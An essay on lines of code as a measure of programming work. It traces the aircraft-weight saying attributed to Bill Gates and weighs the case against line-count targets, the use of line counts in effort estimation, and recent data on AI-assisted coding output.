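# Measuring Programmers by Lines of Code: The Aircraft-Weight Saying and Goodhart's Law

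## The aircraft saying and who said it

A well-known saying in the software trade is that "measuring programming progress by lines of code is like measuring aircraft building progress ..." Most people who repeat it credit Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, but hardly any give a source. The comparison works because an aircraft gets heavier as builders add parts, even though engineers spend much of their effort keeping its weight down. An aircraft that gained a ton this week may be closer to flying or just heavier, and a program that gained a thousand lines may likewise be closer to working or just longer.

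A line of code is one line of a program's source text. A physical line is a line in the file, so layout alone changes the count. A logical line is one complete instruction, even if it spans several physical lines. For example, an instruction to add a price, a tax and a delivery charge is one logical line, but it takes up three physical lines if the programmer puts each item on its own line. When programs were stored on punched cards, the two counts more or less agreed. The textbook page *Software productivity* explains that each card held one statement, so counting the cards gave the length of the program. The usual unit for large programs is the KLOC, a thousand lines of code.

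Managers were routinely counting lines of code by the late 1960s. Norman Fenton, a researcher on software measurement, recalls in *History of software metrics as a subject area* that they used lines per programmer-month to measure productivity and defects per thousand lines to measure quality. Line counts appealed to them because a small tool can produce the figures with almost no effort, the figures are available in the first weeks of a project, long before anyone can try the product, and a number looks more objective than a supervisor's opinion. Batchelder (2003), in *Lines of code per month*, doubted that the practice would ever end, because the figure is "just too easy to compute".

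Line count is a proxy that people use because it is easier to measure than what they care about. Goodhart's law is the claim that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. People often use the aircraft saying to illustrate the law, and they tend to conflate three claims when they do: that line count is a poor measure of progress, that rewarding it makes programmers pad their code, and that it is useless for every purpose. The saying covers only the first claim, and nobody in it earns more by adding weight.

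### Pounds of aircraft designed

The earliest version found so far comes from Usenet, public discussion groups that programmers used heavily before the web. In March 1991, readers of comp.lang.ada, a group for the programming language Ada, were arguing about how much code a programmer should produce. One of them called lines per day "an absurd measure at best" (*Re: ada-c++ productivity*, 1991). Nine days later, on 26 March, Aker joined in with a story from an earlier job (*LOC Lines of Code debate*, 1991).

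The job had been at "a major airplane company", "some years ago". Management told all the programmers to put a line count in their weekly reports, and somebody duly wrote a tool that counted the lines and worked out the difference from the week before. Everyone grumbled. Then one of the programmers came up with an analogy: to judge a software project by its line count was like judging the state of a new airplane "in pounds of aircraft designed". What sensible manager, the programmer asked, would demand such a figure from the aircraft designers every week? (The same programmer allowed that one could work out pounds per man-day once the aircraft was finished, without thinking much of the figure.)

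Aker names neither the company nor the colleague. The date of the post is certain, but the date of the joke rests on memory, and "some years" before 1991 most likely means the 1980s. The quoted wording may not be exact, since few people can recall several sentences of office talk word for word years later. But the setting makes the story believable, because programmers at an aircraft company worked near wing designers and could ask why nobody wanted those designers to report their output in pounds each week.

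In this older version, the colleague spoke of aircraft *designed*, whereas people now usually quote the saying with aircraft *building*. Weight is not such a foolish guide to progress on an assembly line. The drawings fix the final weight in advance, so an airframe at half that weight is roughly half built. A design office has no such total to count towards, and a good week there may be one in which the designers found a way to remove two hundred pounds. Programming is much closer to design, because copying a finished program takes almost no effort and nearly all the labour goes into deciding what the program should be. The objection that weight does track the building of an aircraft is therefore fair, but it applies only to the popular wording.

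Aker also doesn't mention a bonus, a quota or padded code, which later tellers tend to add. The programmers had to report a number they thought meaningless, and they made a joke about it. Aker doesn't say whether any of them went on to write longer programs to increase the weekly difference.

Two readers replied in the same thread. George Harrison, a professor of computer science at Norfolk State University, wrote "Excellent analogy!" and asked for a better measure to give to a software engineering class, since the only one he had thought of was how much coffee and soft drink programmers consume per hour. Robert Eachus suggested counting documented design decisions. On 29 March Franzkowiak (1991), in *LOC discussion*, writing from a US Air Force address, copied the story out again for the group. Neither Harrison nor Eachus treated the comparison as an old joke or mentioned Gates. Both had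 long experience of this argument, so their silence is evidence, though thin, that the saying was not yet widely known in the spring of 1991.

### "Bill Gates' crack"

Three years later, the saying was attributed to Bill Gates. On 4 March 1994, Carruth (1994) posted *coding metrics???* to the newsgroup comp.compilers, asking for information on measuring code. Carruth mentioned a rule of thumb of eight lines a day and COCOMO, a model that predicts a project's effort from its size. Someone else added a comment in square brackets beneath the question, saying they "hardly need repeat Bill Gates' crack" about lines of code and the weight of aircraft. No earlier attribution to Gates has turned up.

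The message header names only Carruth, but the comment is almost certainly by the group's moderator, John Levine. Every message to the group went through Levine, who explains in *comp.compilers monthly message and Frequently Asked Questions* that he reads what comes in, edits it a little and posts it. An ordinary reader could reply to Carruth but could not add text beneath Carruth's signature in the same message. The header's keywords are a small confirmation, since they include "comment" next to "question". The answer that Geoff (1994) sent four days later, *Re: coding metrics???*, has the single keyword "tools" and no note beneath it. Geoff, who worked for a firm that sold measuring software, described the firm's products and did not respond to the joke.

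Levine was a well-placed witness. He had co-written *Lex & Yacc*, a handbook on two standard tools for building compilers, and he followed the trade's daily discussions. His comment that he hardly needed to repeat the remark implies that he thought his readers already knew it as Gates's, so the attribution must be at least some months older than March 1994. The word "crack" suggests that Gates said it aloud. But Levine didn't say when, where or to whom, and he may have heard it third-hand like everyone else.

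His readers could have met the saying in several places. The general press had begun to take an interest in measuring software, and *The Economist* ran an article on the subject on 23 January 1993. Aharonian (1993) posted a summary of the article to comp.lang.ada under the title *The Economist says*. The summary covers a ranking of countries by productivity and a rival measure called function points, which scores a program by its inputs, outputs, inquiries, files and interfaces. It does not mention aircraft, though the full article may.

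It may matter more that Levine's 1994 comment reported the remark indirectly, after the word "that", without quotation marks. The words after "that" exactly match the sentence people now quote as Gates's. Perhaps the saying already had a fixed form, and Levine reproduced it. Or perhaps he paraphrased, and later readers took his paraphrase for a quotation, in which case the famous wording is Levine's, whoever made the joke. His paraphrase could have spread this way, since by his own guess he had over 100,000 readers, and he kept the archive on the web, where anyone could find and copy the sentence.

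Another wording also circulates under Gates's name. C2 Wiki's *Lines Of Code*, a page on an early wiki for programmers, has Gates comparing line counts to "measuring progress on an airplane by how much it weighs". *No Single Metric Captures Productivity*, a chapter by two Google researchers (Jaspan and Sadowski, 2019), opens with the identical sentence. Its second half is closer to the airplane company story on comp.lang.ada than to the comp.compilers comment, since Aker's colleague also used the exact words "measuring progress on an airplane". The five shared words could be chance, because there are few other ways to phrase the comparison. They could also mean that one of the two Gates quotations grew out of the comp.lang.ada story, or out of whatever joke lay behind it, and was later attributed to him.

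### Whether Gates said it

The later attributions add very little to Levine's. A writer for Oracle's blog introduces the saying with "Bill Gates once said" and gives no source. DaedTech's *Alternatives to Lines of Code* (2016) admits to having no original source and says only that Gates "is reputed" to have made the remark. A reader commenting on Batchelder's post quotes the saying and cites Wikiquote, the collaborative collection of quotations, at an address from the site's early years. In a 2024 copy of Wikiquote's page *Bill Gates*, the dated quotations run from 1980 to 2023, many of them sourced to a speech or an interview, and the aircraft saying is not among them. Websites that copy the attribution from one another do not provide independent evidence for it, and the original source remains unidentified.

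So the case for Gates rests on the 1994 comment and on how well the remark suits him. Microsoft's programmers had worked for years with IBM, which judged programming by the KLOC, and they resented that measure; *Has any programmer ever been paid per line of code*, a question-and-answer page, records the frustration. People at Microsoft also already described bad code as overweight, which could easily have led to the aircraft comparison. "Programs today get very fat," Gates complained in an interview for the 1986 book *Programmers at Work*, which the Wikiquote page excerpts. Letwin (1992), a Microsoft programmer, mocks the "obesity" of a version of the DOS operating system written by IBM in the tirade *Re: Can IBM write code?*

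This argument would work equally well if Gates had never said anything of the kind. A listener who knew about the quarrel with IBM and heard a good anonymous joke about counting lines would naturally attribute it to Gates. A discussion on Hacker News shows this association. A commenter called pdkl95 quoted a passage from a PBS documentary in which Microsoft executive Steve Ballmer scorns IBM's KLOCs, and another commenter answered at once that this "ties in nicely" with the Gates quote. Neither Ballmer's passage nor Letwin's tirade mentions aircraft, though Letwin had every reason to use his boss's best line on the subject if he knew it.

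The older version, credited to someone else, is weaker evidence against Gates than it first seems. According to Carroll (1993), in *Big Blues*, IBM telephoned Gates about software for its personal computer just after the Fourth of July weekend of 1980, so he had most of the 1980s to lose patience with IBM's methods and say so. The airplane programmer's "some years ago" falls in the same decade. Gates may have made the remark first, and the programmer may have been repeating it, although Aker plainly believed that the colleague had made it up on the spot. Two people may also have thought of the comparison independently, since weight is an obvious wrong way to judge an aircraft.

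On the available evidence, it is more likely that programmers were passing the joke around and that Gates either repeated it or was credited with it. If he repeated it, Aker and Levine were both right. An unknown programmer made the comparison, and some years later Gates got a laugh with it from people who remembered that he had said it. When IBM called, Microsoft's offices were in Bellevue, across the lake from Boeing's home city of Seattle, so Gates could easily have heard a joke from an aircraft company's programmers. However, Aker does not say that the company was Boeing, and the only Boeing joke on record here, which C2 Wiki prints directly below the Gates quotation, is that the plane is ready to fly when the paperwork weighs as much as the aircraft.

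Gates seems never to have disowned the saying, but this is weak evidence that he said it. He is also supposed to have declared in 1981 that 640K of memory, the limit on the early IBM PC, ought to be enough for anybody. He has denied saying this. In a 1989 speech that appears on the Wikiquote page *Bill Gates*, he said he had expected the move from 64K to 640K to last about ten years, but people ran into the limit after about six. In a 1993 interview he blamed the limit on the microprocessor. He had a reason to correct the invented remark, which made him look foolish, yet people still quote it. He would have less reason to disown the aircraft saying, which makes him look clever, even if he never said it.

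Until someone produces a speech, an interview or a memo, a careful writer can say only that the saying is "attributed to Bill Gates", preferably mentioning the unnamed programmer at the airplane company as well. The complaint behind the joke is much better documented. In 1988, three years before the post on comp.lang.ada, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that anyone who insists on counting lines of code should regard them as "lines spent". ploeh blog's *It's striking so quickly the industry forgets that lines of code isn't* (2025) quotes the remark with its author, source title and year.

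## The case against rewarding programmers by the line

Dijkstra (1988) made the remark about "lines spent" almost in passing in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, a talk mainly about how universities should teach programming. He complained that people try to understand something wholly new by comparing it with something familiar, and that with computers the comparisons fail. One such comparison treats a program as a device like any other, except that its manufacture calls for programmers. Dijkstra argued that anyone who believes this will soon be measuring programmers by the lines they produce each month. He called that "a very costly measuring unit because it encourages the writing of insipid code", but put this business objection aside to argue that companies were entering the lines "on the wrong side of the ledger", as income instead of an expense.

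Suppose two programmers each write a payroll program that works equally well, one in 2,000 lines and the other in 6,000. Under a line-count target, meaning any rule or habit that rewards programmers for more lines, the second programmer is credited with three times as much work. By Dijkstra's accounting, which treats lines as spent rather than produced, the second programmer has used three times as many lines to get the same result.

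Dijkstra did not list the work that each line of code creates, but other programmers easily can. Colleagues have to read the lines before they can safely change the program. Somebody has to test them, since any line may contain a mistake, and when the tax rules change somebody has to find every line that depends on them. This work continues for as long as the company uses the program. Dijkstra disliked calling it "maintenance" because the word suggests that programs wear out like cars. Treating lines as a cost has limits, though. A company needs some lines to have a program at all, and a 2,000-line program is no good if it pays people the wrong wages. A cost figure helps a manager only if the manager also knows what the company got for its money, and Dijkstra offered no measure of that.

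Another passage in the talk is an equally strong argument against counting lines, though Dijkstra did not use it as one. Small changes to most machines have small effects, as when pressing a pencil slightly harder makes the line slightly thicker, but changing a single bit in a program can change everything. A programmer may therefore spend a week finding one wrong character in a bank's interest calculation, correct one line, and do the bank more good than a colleague who wrote a thousand lines that week. Dijkstra would probably have disliked the aircraft saying, even though it supports his view, because it too compares a program to a device.

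### Ways to raise the count

Gaming a measure means raising the number without producing more of what it was meant to measure. With physical lines this takes no skill at all. In the programming language C, the following instruction picks the larger of two numbers:

```
if (a > b) max = a; else max = b;
```

Many programmers would lay it out like this:

```
if (a > b)
{
    max = a;
}
else
{
    max = b;
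}
```

Both versions do the same thing, but the line count rises from one to eight. Nobody could accuse the programmer of cheating, because many teams prefer the longer layout for its legibility. A manager can close this loophole by counting logical lines, since both versions have the same number.

Counting logical lines does not stop programmers from raising their count by copying code. For example, a program might need a ten-line date check in five places. A careful programmer writes the check once as a routine and calls it with one line in each place, for a total of 15 lines. A programmer who pastes the whole check into each place has 50. All 50 are instructions that run, so a logical-line counter includes them all. In general, a routine of *n* lines used in *k* places takes *n* + *k* lines if the programmer calls it and *n* × *k* if the programmer pastes it. A 50-line routine used in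 20 places therefore takes 70 lines if called and 1,000 if pasted.

The pasted version also takes more work to maintain. If the date check mishandles leap years, the careful programmer corrects one routine, while the other has to find and correct five copies. The second programmer will also get credit for five corrections if the weekly count includes changed lines.

Programmers can also easily add lines with comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. A standard thirty-line notice at the top of forty files adds 1,200 physical lines. A counter can skip comments, but then programmers get no credit for useful explanations. Dead code, which the program never reaches, is harder to exclude because it looks like other code and no tool can identify all of it in every program.

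The easiest way to raise a line count is to leave old code in place. Suppose a programmer can replace 300 old lines with 100 better ones. A tool like the one at Aker's airplane company would report −200 for that week. If the programmer adds the new lines but leaves the old ones in, the tool would report +100. A manager could count only additions so that deletions don't lower the total, but then a programmer could earn credit every week by rewriting the same hundred lines.

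Code reviewers would catch the cruder tricks for raising a line count, and most programmers would be ashamed to try them. But even an honest programmer could put off tidying old code, knowing that deleting lines would lower the count. The arithmetic shows what a line-count target would reward. Whether programmers respond to that incentive is an empirical question, and the two stories critics tell most often provide little evidence about it.

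### Minus two thousand lines

In 1982, Apple was hurrying to finish the software for its Lisa computer, and managers began requiring programmers to report each week how many lines they had written. Bill Atkinson, who wrote the Lisa's graphics routines, later called QuickDraw, thought this was silly. That week he had rewritten the code for handling regions, irregular areas of the screen such as the visible piece of a half-covered window. The new version ran six times faster and was 2,000 lines shorter, so he wrote "-2000" on the form. Shustek (2010), in *MacPaint and QuickDraw Source Code*, gives a condensed version of an account by Andy Hertzfeld, who worked with Atkinson on the Macintosh.

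In a longer telling, which MacTrast's *Amazing Apple Anecdote* (2012) reprints, Hertzfeld adds that this was the first time Atkinson had to fill in the form. He attributes the speed to a simpler and more general method, and treats the missing lines as a by-product. He was not sure how the managers reacted, but says they stopped asking Atkinson for the form within a few weeks. The Computer History Museum has published the source code of the later Macintosh version of QuickDraw, which is 17,101 lines long. Atkinson's cut was equivalent to more than a tenth of that.

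Atkinson would have scored 2,000 lines higher on the form if he had done no work that week. The story is a very good illustration that line count is a poor measure of progress, but it is much weaker evidence about rewards. Neither telling mentions any pay or ranking that depended on the form, and Atkinson reported the true figure rather than padding it, after which the managers gave up asking.

Atkinson could also safely enter the number he did because Steve Jobs admired his work. When a reporter asked Jobs how many man-years QuickDraw had taken, Atkinson told Jobs he had worked on it on and off for four years, and Jobs told the reporter twenty-four. Shustek explains that Jobs thought one year of Atkinson's work was worth six of an ordinary programmer's. A new recruit without such an admirer might have entered a different number, or put off the rewrite until the managers had lost interest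 in the forms.

Rewarding programmers for deleting lines would also be a mistake, though the story can make it seem sensible. Atkinson's new code was faster because he used a better method, which neither the form nor a bonus for deleted lines would have measured. A reader on Hacker News argued that the code was faster because it was smaller, since Atkinson wrote in assembly language, where a line is roughly one instruction to the processor. But speed depends on how many instructions the processor carries out, and it may carry out a ten-line loop a million times. Programmers sometimes make a program faster by writing a loop out at length, which adds lines.

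### Negative work on OS/2

IBM and Microsoft's quarrel in the mid-1980s involved more people and more money. The two companies were jointly writing OS/2, an operating system for personal computers. According to Carroll, IBM did not measure the quality of code, because that was too subjective, and did not measure its speed until the whole project was finished, so it measured the number of lines each person wrote. Carroll compares this to paying authors by the word, and says it encouraged IBM's programmers to write inefficient software. Big programs ran slowly on the processors of the time and needed a lot of memory, which was very expensive and which customers would have to pay for.

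One of the biggest fights began when a Microsoft developer rewrote 33,000 characters of IBM's code in 200. At forty characters per line, that would cut about 825 lines to five. IBM's people thought this was rude, and even ruder when other Microsoft developers started doing the same to other parts of the system. IBM managers then complained that Microsoft was not doing its share of the work. They said that, measured in lines of code, Microsoft was doing negative work and by that logic should have been paying IBM. It is hard to tell how seriously they meant the part about payment.

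The odd figure at Apple went onto a form and did no harm, but IBM's managers used the same kind of figure as a grievance against Microsoft. The dispute is a good example of perverse accounting, in which an improvement is recorded as a loss. But the Microsoft developers wrote shorter code in spite of the count, and Carroll does not describe anyone at IBM who wrote longer code because of it. The 33,000 characters may have had other causes, since inexperienced people write long-winded code whether or not anybody is counting. Carroll writes that most of IBM's good programmers had started out in older languages, and that the company had retrained staff from its plants as programmers after eliminating their jobs.

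IBM's programmers complained in turn, "with justification" in Carroll's view, that Microsoft's people used obscure tricks to make features run fast, hardly documented their work and tested too little. A later programmer updating such code might misread it and break something. If the 200 characters relied on such a trick, shortening the code made it harder to read, and Dijkstra's ledger would have to include that loss as well. Carroll doesn't describe the rewritten code, so there is no way to know whether it did.

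How much weight IBM gave to the count is also somewhat uncertain. In TUHS's *LOC* (2022), a thread on a mailing list about Unix history, Charles Sauer thought it likely that parts of IBM had heavily emphasized lines of code. But he did not remember any such emphasis in the groups working on AIX, IBM's version of Unix, and suspected there was no "heavy" emphasis in Boca Raton, where IBM was developing OS/2, either. This is an anecdote, and the part about Boca Raton is a guess. Carroll's account is more detailed and names some of the programmers who were there.

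Steve Ballmer's complaint in a 1996 television documentary describes the closest thing in this dispute to a real line-count target. In PBS's *The Television Program Transcripts*, he recalls that IBM measured the size of projects in KLOC and wanted to use that measure to decide how much money each company made from OS/2. Ballmer asked, if a developer had a good idea and could do in 4 KLOC what would otherwise take 20, "should we make less money?" At a flat rate per line, Microsoft would have earned a fifth as much for a smaller and faster program.

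Ballmer was an interested party, recalling a partnership that had ended badly. He says that IBM "wanted" to pay by the line, not that the contract did so, and he is discussing the companies' shares, not programmers' salaries. Even so, his example shows why paying by the line would be a bad rule. A company paid that way earns less whenever one of its programmers finds a way to do the same job in less code, and its managers would eventually notice.

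### Programmers who were told what to aim for

Neither story compares similar programmers working towards different goals. Gerald Weinberg and Edward Schulman made that comparison in an experiment published in 1974 as *Goals and Performance in Computer Programming*. They gave five teams the same programming assignment but told each to concentrate on a different objective: least memory, clearest output, clearest program, fewest statements (roughly, logical lines), or least programming effort. They then ranked every team on all five objectives. In the table, 1 is the best rank, and "2–3" marks a tie.

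| What the team aimed for | Memory | Clear output | Clear program | Few statements | Little effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least memory | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Clearest output | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2–3 |
| Clearest program | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fewest statements | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2–3 |
| Least effort | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Four of the five teams came first on the objective they had been given, and the team that aimed for a clear program came second on clarity. No team did well on everything. The team that hurried wrote the least clear program, and the team that saved memory took the most effort. This is the most useful evidence of the period for critics of line-count targets, because it suggests that programmers shift their work towards whatever objective a manager names, and that other qualities suffer when they do.

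Program length varied with the teams' goals. The team that aimed for few statements wrote the shortest program and had the least clear output. The team with the clearest output wrote the longest program, which was also the clearest to read. That team would have earned the biggest bonus from a manager who paid by the line and the smallest from one who paid for brevity. This result counts against reading Atkinson's "-2000" as proof that shorter is better.

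However, the experiment had only one team for each objective, so some of the differences may be due to who was on which team. Weinberg and Schulman's results make it plausible that programmers would pad their code if a manager rewarded length, but the teams were given instructions rather than bonuses, and the only team with a goal for length was asked to write fewer statements.

### From lines to tokens

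The best-known recent story about ranking programmers by volume comes from Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022, but the well-documented part involves a request for code samples, not a line count. Three weeks after the purchase, Fortune (2022) reported, Musk summoned everyone who could "actually write software" and asked them to send a summary of what their code had achieved in about six months, with up to ten screenshots of its "most salient lines". Fortune (2023), drawing on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, reported that his cousins James and Andrew Musk led the code reviews and the layoffs of thousands of people.

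The claim that the reviewers counted lines rests on weaker sources. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Code Review on Printed Paper*, an excerpt from an insider's comic book about Twitter, describes engineers from Tesla, Musk's car company, who had little time and didn't know Twitter's systems, so they fell back on counting the files each person had changed and the lines each had added and removed. On the Unix history mailing list, someone passed on the "word on the street" that Musk had ranked the engineers by lines of code. If these accounts are right, Twitter's engineers still had no chance to pad their code, since they had written it before anybody told them it would count. The measure could still have hurt engineers with Atkinson's habits. Any padding would have come later, from engineers who kept their jobs and expected another count.

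By 2026, some employers were looking at how much AI each employee used, measured in tokens, the small fragments of text that AI models read and write. Companies that sell access to the models usually charge by the token, so employers can easily see these figures, and some put them on leaderboards. *What is Tokenmaxxing* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a resulting Silicon Valley trend in which employees use AI as much as possible to impress managers and co-workers. If that description is accurate, the trend is gaming in the full sense, and closer to padding than anything that happened at Apple or on OS/2. Tokens are also a worse proxy than lines of code, which at least end up in the program, because an employee can use a million tokens on attempts that are thrown away.

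The fashion did not last long. Constantin (2026) reported in June that Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard for AI use and that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping what their employees could use. The following month Scott Wu, the chief executive of Cognition, said that technology companies had got "carried away" with token leaderboards and should measure employees on output instead (Rogelberg, 2026). Cognition sells an AI programming agent, so Wu might have been expected to welcome heavy use. But managers who counted lines also thought they were measuring output, so the value of Wu's advice depends on how companies measure it.

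Higher bills do not prove that anyone was gaming the measure. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'You just hired a million bad employees'*, reported one executive's private estimate that spending on tokens had risen from $20,000 in December to $1 million in July. The company was not cutting back, because it did not want people to stop using AI. That fiftyfold rise could include a great deal of useful work. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026) found that costs were rising without a similar jump in productivity, which would happen if employees were using tokens for show or if they were still learning to use a new tool. Employers did at least notice quickly, because wasted tokens appear on the next bill. The cost of padded code is harder to see because it is spread over years of slow repairs that nobody adds up.

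## The case for counting lines of code

A manager who doesn't pay programmers by the line can still use line count as a size estimate, to predict or compare the effort that whole projects take. Programmers have no reason to pad their code for such a count, so most of the case against line-count targets doesn't apply to it. Its defenders don't use it to judge a week's progress. They say only that a 100,000-line program usually takes far more work than a 10,000-line one. George Harrison agreed in 1991, in the same reply that praised the story Aker had posted, but pointed out that 40 lines can sometimes take weeks.

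### Predicting effort from size

The best-known defence comes from Steve McConnell, who writes books on software development and cost estimation. In passages that appear in Coding Horror's *Diseconomies of Scale and Lines of Code*, he says that size affects a project's effort, cost and schedule more than anything else, including the type of software and the people writing it. Borrowing Churchill's joke about democracy, he calls line count "a terrible way to measure software size" and says that the alternatives are worse. Function points, the main rival, need a person to score each program, whereas a tool can take a few minutes to count the lines in every program a company has ever written. McConnell adds that if lines don't track effort in a particular company, it should count something that does.

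The effort needed to write a program grows faster than the program's size. By McConnell's industry averages, a 10,000-line program takes 13.5 staff-months (a staff-month is one person's work for a month). A 100,000-line program takes 170, compared with the 135 it would take if effort grew in proportion to size.

COCOMO, the model that Carruth asked about in 1994, expresses the same pattern as a formula. Barry Boehm published it in 1981, and its basic version for small projects of a familiar kind is:

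effort in person-months = 2.4 × KLOC^1.05

For 10 KLOC, the formula gives 2.4 × 10^1.05, or about 27 person-months. For 100 KLOC, it gives about 302. Because the exponent is slightly above 1, ten times the code takes about eleven times the work.

These answers look more precise than they are. COCOMO's 27 person-months is double McConnell's figure for a program of the same length, and real projects vary much more. A table on Coding Horror gives a range of 2,000 to 25,000 lines per person per year for projects of 10,000 lines, so one person could take from five months to five years to write one. For projects of 100,000 lines, the range is 1,000 to 20,000 lines a year, or 60 to 1,200 person-months, which includes COCOMO's estimate of 302.

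An estimator also has to guess the line count before anyone has written the program, and guessing half the true figure roughly halves the estimate. The intermediate version of COCOMO adds 15 "cost drivers", scored by the estimator's judgement, which are meant to narrow the range. A company's own records probably help more. If its last six payroll programs were all written at about 4,000 lines a year, it has little reason to expect 25,000 for the seventh.

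### Aircraft by the pound

Cost estimators have judged aircraft by weight for decades. RAND, an American research institute, built a series of models called DAPCA to predict what a military aircraft would cost to develop and build. Large, Campbell and Cates (1976) reported in *Parametric Equations for Estimating Aircraft Airframe Costs* that weight and speed explained differences in cost better than any other objective characteristic RAND tried. A later version, DAPCA IV, uses an aircraft's empty weight, its maximum speed and the number to be built. Raj (2024) teaches this model in *Cost Considerations*, a set of slides for aircraft design students at Virginia Tech, and quotes a textbook author's remark that "Aircraft are bought by the pound." For the software on board, Raj teaches COCOMO, which estimates cost from the number of lines of code.

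The weight equations predict total cost fairly well. *A Comparison of Cost Models for Fighter Aircraft* (Large, 1977) compared estimates with actual costs for four American fighters, and the two versions of DAPCA III were off by an average of 12 and 13 percent. This was an easy test for three of the fighters, which were in the data used to derive the equations. The F-15 was not, and the model still came within about 11 percent of its cost. Some of this accuracy comes from errors in parts of the total cancelling out. For example, DAPCA III predicted nearly twice the actual cost of mock-ups and test items for the F-14, and half the actual cost for the F-111.

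Brooks Moses (2010), who estimates software projects, tried something similar at home in *Measuring aircraft by weight*, prompted by the saying attributed to Gates. Moses fitted a straight line to the empty weights and list prices of Boeing's airliners from the 737 to the 777, then used it to predict the prices of two models of the new 787. The prediction was off by 0.02 percent for the 787-8 and 11.2 percent for the 787-9. The first result must be partly luck. Price is also a doubtful measure of effort, because airlines pay for seats and range, and a bigger aircraft would sell for more even if it had been no harder to design. But Moses claimed only that line count can indicate how much work a whole project will take, not how close the program is to finished, since much of the work is testing and debugging.

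Equations that predict an aircraft's cost from its weight go wrong when designers spend extra hours making a part lighter, because the predicted cost falls while the real cost rises. DAPCA assumes an aluminium aircraft, so Raj's slides multiply the predicted hours by 1.1 to 1.8 for graphite-epoxy, a composite that designers often choose because it is lighter. Bill Atkinson's shorter, faster graphics code would have misled a line-counting estimator in the same way. Estimators can correct for composites because they know what the aircraft is made of, but they have no equally simple table for how clever a piece of code is.

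The programmer in Aker's story called pounds per man-day "not a very useful number" even for a finished aircraft. That was too harsh, since RAND's estimators used the weights and working hours of finished aircraft to price new ones. But it was a fair reply to the programmer's managers, who wanted a figure every week. RAND's model, DAPCA, predicts the cost of a whole aircraft and does not use the number of pounds designed each week.

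### The same program in two languages

Capers Jones, a consultant who spent decades collecting data on software projects, objects to line counts even when nobody games them. One line in a high-level language can do the work of many lines of assembly language, so Jones argues that measuring lines per month makes programmers look less productive when they use the better language.

Suppose two teams write the same product. The first uses assembly language and takes 10,000 lines and 20 months. The second uses a high-level language and takes 2,000 lines and 8 months. The second team finishes a year earlier, but counting lines per month makes it look half as productive, because it wrote 250 lines a month and the first team wrote 500.

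This is because some of the work doesn't depend on the language. Somebody has to find out what customers want, decide how the product should behave and write the manual. Say this takes either team five months. The assembly team then spent 15 months writing 10,000 lines, and the other team spent three months writing 2,000. Both wrote code at the same rate, about 667 lines a month. The second team's overall figure is lower only because it spread the same five months over fewer lines.

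This is a strong objection to using lines per month to measure productivity, but a weaker one to using line counts to estimate effort. Basic COCOMO would predict 27 person-months for the 10,000 lines and about five for the 2,000. Both predictions are wrong for these invented teams, but they correctly show that the shorter program takes less work. The main difficulty in estimating comes when past projects were written in one language and the new one will be written in another. A company that has always written assembly language can't use its old rate of 500 lines a month to plan its first project in a high-level language, and Jones's preferred measure, function points, was partly an attempt to get around this problem.

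### What the AI studies counted

AI tools now write much of the code at many companies, and they can produce a lot of it very quickly. Two large studies from 2026 appear to disagree about how much this achieves, mainly because they counted different things.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, and it is merged when the team accepts it. Developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise, so the company was not obviously merging more bad code.

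The researchers also checked whether developers had split their work into smaller pieces to reach the target. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which is good evidence against splitting but little evidence that the extra lines were needed, because long-winded code would also make pull requests bigger. He and colleagues acknowledge that their checks "do not show the value of the added code". They also found that the share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Undone changes are a crude sign of trouble, since a team may live with a fault for months or fix it without undoing anything.

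Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar one from a year earlier. The increase of 180 percent that people often quote from this study is in commits, the small bundles of changes that programmers save as they work, and it is the combined effect of three generations of tools. The researchers also measured activity at other stages, from writing code to releasing a finished version:

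| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Level after adopting AI tools (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The two studies roughly agree on pull requests, which doubled at one company in the study by He and colleagues and rose an estimated two and a half times in the study by Demirer and colleagues. Only Demirer and colleagues also measured releases, which rose by just 30 percent. They attribute the smaller increase to the remaining human work, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release, which AI had not sped up as much.

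Line count looks like a very poor measure of value in this comparison. It rose about seventeenfold, far more than anything else on the list, while releases changed far less. Releases are an imperfect measure too, because one may contain a single fix and another a year's worth of new features, so developers could be putting more into each. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps had become more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The marketplaces leave out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit may lie. Even so, if lines of code tracked value before AI, they now track it much less closely.

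### A million lines a month

In December 2025, Microsoft engineer Galen Hunt advertised a job on LinkedIn with a goal that seemed to revive line counting, "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". The advertisement, reproduced in Van Deursen's *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, also says that Hunt wanted to remove every line of C and C++, two older programming languages, from Microsoft by 2030. Readers took this to mean that AI would rewrite Windows. Four days later, Hunt added a correction saying that the team was researching ways to translate code between languages. A Microsoft executive also told Windows Latest that the company had no plan to rewrite Windows 11 with AI (*Microsoft denies rewriting Windows 11 using AI*, 2025).

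The goal is real, but it is a research target for translating existing programs, mainly into Rust, a newer language. Line count is a fairer measure of translation than of new programming because the old program fixes the size of the job in advance, as drawings fix the final weight of an airframe. A team that has translated 400,000 of a million old lines has covered 40 percent of the code, and padding the new Rust code would not raise that figure. This works only if the team counts the old lines, because counting the new ones would bring back the usual problems.

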